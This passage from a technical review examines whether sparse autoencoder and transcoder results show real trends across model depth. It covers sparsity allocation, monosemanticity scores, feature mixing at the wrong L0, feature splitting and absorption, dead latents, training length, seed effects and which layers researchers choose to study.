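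### Why the hump is not a pure property of the layers

A rough calculation shows how much of the allocation could be due to some layers being harder to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues varied the budget from 5 to 20 latents per layer, average FVU fell in proportion to L0^−0.13, so doubling the budget lowered FVU by about 9%. Suppose each layer follows FVU = c · L0^−0.13, with a larger c for harder layers. For a fixed total budget, total FVU is then lowest when each layer's number of latents is proportional to c^0.88.

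| Layers | FVU with ten latents per layer | Latents predicted from difficulty | Latents received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | About 5–12% | 2 to 5 | 13.8 |
| Layer 16 | Over 40% | At least 14 | 14.36 |
| Late layers before the last | Around 25% | About 9 | Few, falling toward the end |
| Layer 36 | Under 4% | Under 2 | 0.90 |

The middle layers receive about as many latents as their difficulty predicts. Layer 3 receives roughly three to six times that prediction, and the late layers receive fewer latents than predicted. The correlation of 0.85 excludes the first four and last nine layers, where the allocation differs most from what difficulty predicts.

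Zhuo and colleagues attribute both departures to the cross-layer design. A latent at layer 3 can help predict 34 outputs, while one at layer 36 can help predict only one, and earlier latents may already have predicted most of that output. The selection rule also favors early latents, because it ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the combined length of all the directions they write. If each direction had length 1, the combined length would be 6 for a latent at layer 1, which writes to 36 layers, and 1 for a latent at layer 36, so the same activation would score six times higher at layer 1.

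The baseline's FVU profile has a related problem. Per-Layer TopK selects ten latents at each layer, but it is still a cross-layer transcoder, so later outputs can also draw on earlier latents. The prediction at layer 1 uses 10 latents, while the prediction at layer 16 can use 160 and the one at layer 36 can use 360. This makes the rise in FVU from the early to the middle layers more convincing, because the middle layers do worse despite having more latents available. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the last layers may be simpler or may just benefit from more latents.

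### What separate transcoders show

One check is to train a separate transcoder for every layer. Lange and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* and compared the result with a cross-layer transcoder trained in the same way. Both used JumpReLU, standardized activations, and about 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, L0 was often more than three times higher at the first layer than at later ones, and the late layers were especially sparse. The separate transcoders had a similar L0 at every layer.

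The similar L0 across the separate transcoders is good evidence that the cross-layer design produced the trend, but weaker evidence that all layers of GPT-2 small are equally sparse. Lange and colleagues trained these transcoders together on the sum of their losses, but the transcoders share no parameters, so this is equivalent to using the same λ at every layer. A similar L0 then means that, at about the same number of active latents in each layer, activating another would no longer reduce the error enough to offset the sparsity penalty. The layers could still differ in how much variance remains unexplained.

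Lange and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand to compute the logical function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with about two active latents at the first layer and none at the second. Its first-layer latents stored the answers for different inputs. Separate transcoders for each layer had a second-layer latent that fired only when the answer was true. A layer can therefore have an L0 of zero even when the network needs its computation.

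Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which rises very little when an active latent writes to more layers. In their JumpReLU transcoders, the penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's directions, which grows only as √N when the latent writes to N layers with equal strength. They suggest penalizing each layer separately. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in the spread of L0, so the form of the penalty may not be the main cause. Even with separate penalties, one early latent that writes to several layers adds only one to L0.

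The shape of the trend also varies among cross-layer models. L0 is highest at the first layer in GPT-2 small and in the middle of Qwen3-8B-Base. In their multi-layer models for Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues saw allocations "rise through the network and drop near the end". All three have sparse final layers, as expected if latents from earlier layers contribute much of the reconstruction there.

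Zhuo and colleagues compared only cross-layer designs, so we have to infer how FVU would change if each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base had its own separately trained transcoder. Each layer's latents would specialize in one output, which should help early layers most, because their latents serve the most outputs in a cross-layer design. Late layers would lose the most help from earlier layers' latents. Both changes would raise FVU in late layers relative to early ones, so the fall after layer 19 would probably shrink and might disappear.

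### Curves from separately trained SAEs

Released collections of SAEs avoid sharing between layers, and some include several values of L0. Lieberum and colleagues varied λ at each layer and plotted fidelity against sparsity for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying through both models. This is evidence against abrupt changes between neighboring layers, but performance could still gradually rise, fall, or rise and then fall with depth.

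*Llama Scope* uses one L0 for all 32 layers, so it provides one point on each layer's curve. It reports that SAEs on the residual stream generally did better than those on attention or MLP outputs, but it draws no conclusion about a trend with depth. Its measure of explained variance would also complicate a comparison between layers, because it divides the reconstruction error by the mean squared norm of the activations without first subtracting the mean activation. Suppose the SAEs at two layers both leave 20% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.20), but the mean activation makes up three quarters of the mean squared norm at one layer and none at the other. The measure gives 95% for the first and 80% for the second.

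Two other sets of SAEs show a clearer trend with depth. In the GPT-2 small sweep by Gao and colleagues, error at constant L0 rose with depth until the last two layers. The model card for the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* describes 30 residual stream SAEs with identical settings, whose explained variance is highest at layer 11 (0.989) and lowest at the final layer (0.873). Massive activations could produce this second pattern if the evaluation included first tokens, because they add a lot of easily reconstructed variance until they shrink near the model's end.

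These results don't consistently show a hump. But they don't directly contradict the Qwen3 result, because the residual stream contains everything earlier layers added, while a transcoder predicts only what one MLP block adds. A layer could add something hard to predict to a stream that remains easy to reconstruct.

### When "later layers are sparser" means something

The size of a depth trend can depend heavily on what is held equal across layers. Suppose that two layers follow the power law from Qwen3-8B-Base, and that the late layer's FVU is twice the early layer's at any given L0. With the same k, both layers have the same L0. With the same λ, the late layer uses about 1.8 times as many latents. To match the early layer's FVU, it would need about 200 times as many, because a tenfold increase in L0 lowers FVU by only about a quarter. The last figure lies far outside the range that Zhuo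 and colleagues tested, but even a 9% difference in FVU corresponds to a twofold difference in L0.

If the SAEs were trained with TopK or a target L0, a lower L0 in late layers only reflects the value chosen for those layers. The same is true of comparisons between released SAEs whose L0 values were picked from a list of options. If every layer was trained with the same λ on raw activations, the lower L0 is partly due to the network and partly due to the scale of the activations.

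If researchers used one λ on activations with equal variance, finding fewer active latents per token in late layers is informative but narrow. It means that additional latents stop reducing the error enough to offset the sparsity penalty sooner in those layers. This can happen either because a few latents explain nearly everything or because even many explain little, so researchers should report FVU alongside L0 to distinguish the two. To claim that late latents fire on fewer tokens, researchers should use the same L0, width and counting window at every layer and describe the whole distribution of firing frequencies. In a cross-layer transcoder, fewer late latents means only that the joint model needs few new ones there.

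The version closest to the ordinary meaning, that late layers need fewer latents to reach the same FVU, has little support. A layer with a higher FVU than another at the same L0 needs more latents to match the other's FVU. Later layers therefore need more latents through most of GPT-2 small, the final layer of SmolLM2-135M needs more than its middle layers, and the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base need more than its early ones. The exceptions are the last two layers of GPT-2 small and the late layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, where the number needed falls, but help from earlier latents could explain this.

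## Monosemanticity across depth

Two layers can have equally sparse dictionaries and still differ in how many concepts each latent responds to. The claim that late layers are more monosemantic is about this second property, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. A monosemantic latent responds to one concept, but that definition leaves open how broad a concept can be. A latent that fires on dogs, cats and horses has one meaning if "animal" counts as a concept and three if it doesn't. Researchers rely on scores instead, and every common score can rise for reasons other than a latent having a single meaning.

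### What the scores reward

Human judgment is the usual standard, but people may understand "one meaning" differently, so some researchers give them a task with a right answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used intruder detection. For each latent, they took four passages that activate it and one that does not, highlighted the active tokens (and random tokens in the fifth passage), and asked which passage was the odd one out. They did the task themselves on 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the task, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection.

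Intruder detection favors latents that respond to a single token. If a latent fires on every occurrence of "bank", the same word is highlighted in four passages, so the intruder is obvious even though the latent responds to both the river and finance senses. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein structure prediction model, describes a similar effect. Latents for single amino acids were interpretable "by construction" and partly accounted for an apparent link between interpretability and stability. The study also found that almost no latents in a band of high firing frequency were clearly interpretable. Raters can also succeed at some forced-choice tasks by eliminating wrong answers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) warns that this gives different vision models different chance levels, and chance levels could differ between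 layers too.

A polysemantic latent can get a high auto-interpretability score if its explanation lists all its meanings. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) therefore goes too far in equating a high score with monosemanticity. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, one latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation that mentioned only buffers scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while one that listed the unrelated meanings scored 0.95 and 0.93.

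A monosemantic latent can also score badly. Paulo and colleagues gave the explaining model passages of only 32 tokens, which may be too short to reveal a pattern that depends on longer context. They also found a latent at layer 32 that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input, and its detection score was only 0.6. If such latents are more common near the output, scores based on input text will understate how interpretable late layers are.

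For vision models, researchers can measure how similar a latent's activating images are. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which uses a separate image model, called the encoder, to judge similarity:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's representations of the two images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported values, which reach 1.00, fit a weighted average.)

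The choice of encoder affects MS. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that two images have an average similarity of 0.52 with the encoder CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3. MS was consistently higher with CLIP. Using one encoder for every layer removes this problem, but if that encoder groups images by the objects in them, a latent for stripes will still get a low score because stripes appear on zebras, shirts and flags, even though "stripes" is one concept.

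Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. For pairs of images that activate a latent, it measures how much their sets of active latents overlap. If two images each have ten active latents and share five, the overlap is 5/15. The score favors concepts that always appear with the same other concepts. A latent for bird wings tends to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while one for the color red can fire alongside almost any other. If early latents represent colors and textures and late ones represent objects, both scores would rise with depth even if the early latents were just as monosemantic.

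### Published profiles

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of layers, using the residual stream of the small language model Pythia-70M. The table lists it alongside two later comparisons.

| Study and network | L0 | Dictionary width | λ | Scores with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia-70M | Free to vary, and not reported with the scores | 1,024 | 0.00086 at every layer | Lead over older methods shrinks |
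| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 30 to 66, depending on the layer | 131,072 | Not given | Low in the earliest layers, then flat |
| Pach and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L | 19.2 to 19.9 | 4,096 (3,072 at the output) | None (BatchTopK) | Rise until layer 22, then flat |

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare SAE latents with directions found by older methods such as independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE latents scored far higher in early layers, but about the same as ICA at layer 4 and barely higher than the alternatives at the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features may be more complex or easier to explain by their effect on the output. The fixed λ is another possible cause. They don't mention rescaling activations when they describe training, so L0 could have changed with depth. Activation norms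 don't always grow with depth in EleutherAI models, which include Pythia, so it isn't clear which layers this would have favored.

In the Gemma 2 9B profile, one setting, L0, jumped between neighboring layers, for example from 52 at layer 12 to 30 at layer 13 and 56 at layer 14. If such differences had a large effect, scores should have jumped too, but Paulo and colleagues describe them as constant after the first few layers. Provided they scored both high-L0 and low-L0 layers, L0 differences of this size seem to matter little for fuzzing and detection. L0 is also an unlikely cause of the low scores in the earliest layers, because layers 0 to 2 have L0 values of 30 to 36, much like those of layers 16 to 23.

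The trend changes when explanations are scored on the model's outputs. Paulo and colleagues also strengthened individual latents in Gemma 2 9B, let the model continue a text, and tested whether a written explanation of the latent matched the resulting change in the continuation. These intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. By the other measure, latents in the same network became easier to explain only over the first few layers.

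Results also depend on how much effort goes into the explanations. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that refines its explanations of latents over several rounds. Before refinement, its explanations of how latents affect the output scored 0.468 at layer 24 and 0.230 at layer 0. Afterward, the two layers were nearly equal, at about 0.7. On a broader score, layer 18 improved from 2.62 to 3.94, the same final score as layer 0. Refinement changes only the explanations, so the initial gap between layers 0 and 24 doesn't show that their latents differ in interpretability.

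The vision comparison is the best controlled of the three. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and calculated MS with two encoders. The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs with four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Average MS (DINOv2 encoder) | Average MS (CLIP encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
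| 11 | 19.4 | 75.1% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 17 | 19.2 | 72.6% | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 19.7 | 74.9% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 23 | 19.9 | 74.0% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Output | 19.9 | 77.1% | 0.19 | 0.61 |

L0 and variance explained are each nearly the same at every layer, as is width except at the output, so differing settings can't explain the rise in MS. Average MS (with the CLIP encoder) also rises with depth in a second vision model, SigLIP, from 0.51 at layer 11 to 0.53 at layer 21 and 0.62 at the last layer.

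These controls matter because MS falls sharply as L0 rises. At the output of CLIP, with a wider dictionary, the average MS was 0.37 for an L0 of 1, 0.19 for 10, 0.16 for 20 and 0.07 for 50. Comparing an early-layer SAE with an L0 of 50 to a late-layer SAE with an L0 of 10 could therefore show a steep rise in MS even if the layers were alike.

It is less certain that the rise in CLIP is a rise in monosemanticity. Pach and colleagues validated MS by showing people the top 16 images for each of two units and asking which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". When the two scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, about the gap between layers 11 and 22, people chose the unit with the higher MS 66% of the time. But all the units in this test came from the final layers of CLIP and SigLIP or from SAEs trained on them. The test therefore can't show whether MS is as accurate for an early latent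 that represents a texture as for a late one that represents an object. The rise could reflect a shift from textures to objects, which would be a trend in abstraction rather than monosemanticity.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that latents in early layers were the easiest to explain with word patterns. That measure favors latents that respond to particular words, while MS favors those that respond to particular kinds of scene or object. Both studies controlled L0 and width, so the different measures may explain much of the disagreement, though the networks also differ.

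Paulo and Belrose collected data that could have supported a fairer test in language models. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 32 on the MLP outputs of layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2-135M, then applied intruder detection. But they pooled the results across layers, and the human test covered only about 14 latents per layer, so only a large difference between layers would have been clear.

### How the wrong L0 mixes features

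Using the same L0 at every layer may not be a fair way to compare monosemanticity. The toy data in the first section showed that latents mix features when L0 is above or below the right value for a layer's activations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain why.

Their proof includes a small example of what happens when L0 is too low. Suppose a layer has two features, A and B, with orthogonal directions and a strength of 1 when active. Only A is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE has one latent for each feature but can use only one latent per token.

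If the first latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs the A-only tokens perfectly but misses B completely when both features are active, giving those tokens an error of 1. The average error is 0.40. If the latent instead points along a mixture of A and B in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the error on A-only tokens rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on tokens with both features falls from 1 to 0.08. The average error drops to 0.15, so training favors the mixed latent over the correct one.

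Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same pressure exists with any number of features, as long as some tokens have more active features than the SAE can use. If a latent tilts by a small amount ε toward a feature that the SAE has to leave out, the error on those tokens falls in proportion to ε, while the error on other tokens grows only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

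The proof assumes that the SAE has no biases, but the SAEs in the experiments have them, and their mixing depended on how the features were correlated. In one experiment, the data had five features, of which two were active on average, and an SAE was started at the correct dictionary and trained with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of it. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component, and when there was no correlation, no mixing occurred. This is probably because a bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing helps only if the other active features carry information about it.

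The effect can be large. In the 50-feature data from the first section, the mixed dictionary at an L0 of 5 had 44% lower error than the correct dictionary.

When L0 is too high, the SAE can find what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call degenerate solutions, which also mix features. This is plausibly because an SAE with more latents than it needs can reconstruct the same activation in several ways, so reconstruction error no longer identifies the correct dictionary. An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

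### Looking for the right L0

The correct features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, suppose two latents of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature and are otherwise orthogonal. Their cosine similarity is 0.09. In the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

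The measure has limits, several of which the paper points out. In language models, c_dec can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. It also matches performance on other tests less well at high L0. It cannot rank layers by monosemanticity either. Even random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B would have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, and features that overlap more at one layer would raise c_dec there without any mixing by the SAE. The useful information is how c_dec changes with L0 within a single layer.

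Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that point. c_dec had a clear minimum in Llama, but in Gemma it changed slowly over a wide range of higher L0 values. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plot results for layer 20 but don't state a best L0 for it.

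These results are weak evidence about whether the right L0 changes with depth. The Llama layer belongs to a different network, so only the two Gemma layers with stated values can be compared, and both are in the first half of a 26-layer model. Their similar values make a tenfold difference between them unlikely, but the optima are so broad that one could easily be 150 and the other 250. Switching from BatchTopK to JumpReLU at layer 12 moved the minimum by 50 to 100. The authors say that sweeps at every layer were too expensive and that they have no reason to expect meaningfully different behavior elsewhere.

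A layer may not have a single right L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. The right L0 also depends on dictionary width. For an SAE with only 25 latents trained on the 50-feature data, it was about 7.6 instead of 11.

Indirect evidence from other studies is mixed. The similar L0 values of Lange and colleagues' separate transcoders suggest that the right L0 varies little across the layers of GPT-2 small, if JumpReLU transcoders settle near the right L0 as JumpReLU SAEs do on toy data. The hump that Zhuo and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B-Base suggests that the right L0 does vary with depth, but their training rule allocated latents to reduce reconstruction error, which is not a reliable guide to the right L0.

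### A false peak

If the right L0 does vary, using the same L0 everywhere can create a trend. Suppose that three layers have equally clean features, but that their right L0 values are 60, 200 and 100. To make the example concrete, suppose also that when L0 is too high, the share of clean latents is the right L0 divided by the one used. When L0 is too low, the share is the square of the L0 used divided by the right one, because a low L0 does more damage. A researcher who trains an SAE at every layer with the same L0 would get these results:

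| L0 used at every layer | First layer (right L0: 60) | Second layer (right L0: 200) | Third layer (right L0: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% clean | 9% clean | 36% clean |
| 100 | 60% clean | 25% clean | 100% clean |
| 200 | 30% clean | 100% clean | 50% clean |

With an L0 of 100, the third layer appears to be by far the most monosemantic, but only because that L0 suits it. With an L0 of 60, the peak moves to the first layer, and with 200 it moves to the second. If each layer were trained at its own correct L0, every layer would score 100%, so the artifact here comes from using the same L0 for all of them. The settings test from the first section would detect this problem if it covered several values of L0.

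Real scores might not show such a peak even if it existed. In the CLIP experiments, average MS was highest at an L0 of 1, where the SAE explained only 31% of the variance and mixing should be severe. One reason may be that a low L0 keeps only a latent's strongest activations, which are easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that intruder detection was up to 20 percentage points more accurate for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest. A latent that includes a small part of a second feature may still respond most strongly to its main feature, so scores that emphasize strong activations could miss the mixing.

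The main premise, that the right L0 varies by layer, is also unproven. If the right L0 were 200 at all three layers, training at 100 would leave 25% of latents clean at each, and the comparison would be fair even though every SAE was poor. Testing the premise would require sweeping L0 at many layers of one network, keeping the dictionary width fixed, and evaluating the SAEs with a test such as sparse probing as well as c_dec.

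## Dictionary width, training length and the selection of what is compared

Holding the dictionary width fixed during a sweep of L0 removes one difference between layers, but the same width may be more than large enough for one layer and too small for another. Researchers also choose which layers to study, which SAE to use for each layer, and which latents to score, and any of these choices can create a depth trend.

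### Feature splitting

A wide SAE often has several specialized latents where a narrow SAE has one broad latent, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a narrow SAE might have one latent for animals where a wide SAE has separate latents for dogs, cats and horses. Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may also lead a wide SAE to learn common combinations of features. With a latent for "red car", the SAE can represent a red car using one active latent instead of separate ones for "red" and "car".

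*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) examined what extra width adds at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by adding latents from a 32,768-latent SAE to a 16,384-latent one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.4 to every latent in the narrower SAE tended to reduce the error, so they probably captured something new. More similar latents tended to increase it because they duplicated existing ones. The threshold was higher for GPT-2 small, so it may differ between layers as well as between models.

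Suppose one layer has 8,000 features, another has 64,000, and each gets an SAE with 32,768 latents. The first SAE has about four latents per feature, so many features will split across several latents. The second has about one latent for every two features, so it has to merge some features or leave them out. It will probably leave out mostly rare ones, which contribute little to the error. Raters would then see unusually narrow latents at the first layer and a mixture of broad latents and common features at the second. This makes early latents look more specific if the number of features grows with depth, and late latents look more specific if it shrinks.

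Splitting also changes how often latents fire. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With the same λ, most latents fired less often in the wider SAEs, although a cluster of latents that fired very often remained.

A comparison of layers can be checked by repeating it at several widths, but L0 can change along with width. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs whose estimated causal effect exceeded a threshold. Across the "canonical" SAEs, the defaults for each layer and width, the count rose from 328 in the narrowest to 28,801 in the widest. Across SAEs with matched L0, it rose only to 1,427, so most of the apparent growth came from the higher L0 of the wider canonical SAEs.

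Such differences can vary with depth too. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, L0 at layer 1 was 69 for the narrow SAE (16,384 latents) and 33 for the wide one (131,072). At layer 25, it was 34 for the narrow SAE and 54 for the wide one. The average narrow-SAE latent therefore fired 17 times as often as the average wide-SAE latent at layer 1, but only 5 times as often at layer 25. Someone comparing the two widths could mistake this effect of L0 for much stronger splitting in early layers.

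### Feature absorption

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent already includes its direction. Suppose that a layer represents "starts with S" along direction p and the word "snake" along an orthogonal direction c, both of length 1. The activation on "snake" is p + c. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

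| Dictionary | Active latents on "snake" | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for p, one for c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent for p, one for p + c | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty under either L0 or L1, so training favors it. A negative component along c in the encoder weights of its "starts with S" latent can keep that latent from firing on "snake". A wider SAE has room for more word-specific latents and so for more exceptions. If words with their own latents make up 60% of S-word occurrences, the general latent will fire on only the other 40%.

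An explanation such as "words starting with S" would then predict activity on "snake" where there is none, which lowers the latent's detection score. This problem can occur only in a layer that represents both a general property and particular cases of it. Early layers may be especially prone to it because they represent individual words. Absorption could therefore make early latents look more word-specific and less well-defined than the underlying features are.

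More training doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. They studied only one layer per network, so their results can't show how absorption changes with depth. Comparing absorption rates between layers would require matching L0 and width, since both affect how much an SAE gains by merging general and specific directions.

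The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) tests absorption and several other properties, and its results for Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths depend on the layer. Layers differ most on unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge of a subject without damaging other abilities. Scores were close to zero at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, regardless of width, and higher at earlier layers. Width is therefore unlikely to explain this trend, though the suite evaluated only three layers of each network.

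### Dead and unstable latents

Dead latents make an SAE narrower than its nominal width. Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly during JumpReLU training. Their JumpReLU transcoder ended with an average of about 19,300 live latents per layer out of 32,768. They counted a latent as live if it had fired in the last 8.2 million training tokens.

That average could hide large differences between layers. If 70% of latents were dead at one layer and 10% at another, the second layer would have three times as many live latents at the same nominal width. Its latents could look more specific simply because features were split among more of them. Studies of depth should therefore report the number of live latents at each layer.

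Training length has a similar effect. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion. The number of tokens per latent therefore falls from about 244,000 in the narrowest SAEs to about 15,000 in the widest. SAEs of the same width get the same number of tokens at every layer, so training length differs only when researchers compare SAEs of different widths. But equal token counts don't guarantee that every layer's SAE has finished learning.

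Reconstruction error is a poor test of whether an SAE has finished learning. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens often came close to the reference in reconstruction quality. However, in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a counterpart in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. SAEs for two layers could therefore reconstruct equally well but be at very different stages of learning.

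Auto-interpretability scores didn't rise steadily with the amount of data either. When Ghosh and colleagues selected diverse activations for training instead of random ones, scores were higher in 79% of matched comparisons. This selection favored activations with large norms. A trend in interpretability could therefore depend partly on which activations the SAEs were trained on, even if the network and the number of tokens stayed the same.

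The random seed also affects which latents an SAE learns. According to earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues review, SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different latents. The latents that differ between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. This suggests that SAEs learn the same subspaces but divide them into different latents.

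Seed agreement provides a baseline for studies that match latents between layers. Suppose 25% of latents at one layer have a close match at the next. If two SAEs trained on the first layer with different seeds agree on only 30% of their latents, 25% is close to the highest match rate we could expect between layers. The same 25% indicates a much larger change between layers if the two SAEs agree on 80%. A trend in matching across depth could therefore come from a trend in seed agreement.

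It isn't clear whether seed agreement changes with depth. Ghosh and colleagues used only one layer from each model (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B), so they couldn't compare layers within a model. Their theoretical analysis suggests one way layers could differ. SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same latents if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary. If several dictionaries are tied for best at a layer, more data won't make its SAEs agree.

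### Which layers get studied

Researchers can compare only the layers for which someone has trained SAEs. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two networks, but not at every width. The table lists its residual-stream SAEs.

| Network | Widths at every layer | Other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 and 65,536 | About 1 million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19; four other widths at layer 12 only |
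| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 and 131,072 | About 1 million latents at layers 9, 20 and 31; four other widths at layer 20 only |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | None | 16,384 and 131,072 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131,072 latents at layers 10, 22 and 34 |

The selected layers are about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. They miss the two ends, where some of the clearest changes occur, such as the early rise in explanation scores in Gemma 2 9B and the late fall in reconstruction error in GPT-2 small. The full range of widths exists at only one layer per network, so these SAEs can't show whether feature splitting at the finer steps in width varies with depth.

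Availability then influences which layers researchers study. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) focused its analysis of L0 and width on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because those layers had the most SAEs, though it included other layers in an appendix. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, but the model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends using the SAEs from a subset of layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 of the 1B version and layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of the 4B version. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used layers 17 and 22 of the 1B version and layers 22 and 29 of the 4B version.

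Convention also influences which layers are studied. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained its single-layer SAEs at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about three quarters of the way through, "following standard practice". Its multi-layer methods could choose only from layers 3 to 11. Older SAEs for large proprietary models covered one layer each. As He and colleagues summarize, those for Claude 3 Sonnet used the middle layer, while those for GPT-4 used a layer five sixths of the way through. Comparing the two would not separate the effect of depth from the effects of network, dictionary width and activation function.

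Sometimes an earlier claim about interpretability determines the choice of layer. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on only layers 3 and 4 of an eight-layer chess-playing transformer. They cite limited computing power and preliminary work in which these layers seemed the most interpretable. They also describe training on middle layers as common practice because those layers "often contain the most interpretable representations". Their source is a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which used probes to find meaningful neurons in language models, so it isn't direct evidence about transcoder latents in a chess model.

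The resulting transcoder has many interpretable latents, for concepts such as forks and pins. This is good evidence that layers 3 and 4 are interpretable, but not that they are more interpretable than the other six layers. If later researchers cite such results to justify choosing middle layers, the case for those layers will seem stronger even though no one has tested the others.

Choosing the best layer in a pilot study also exaggerates its advantage. Suppose all eight layers have a true average score of 0.70, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the eight measured scores will be about 0.77 on average. A new sample of latents from the winning layer would average 0.70. But the researcher needs new scores for the other layers too, or the recorded scores will still show a gap.

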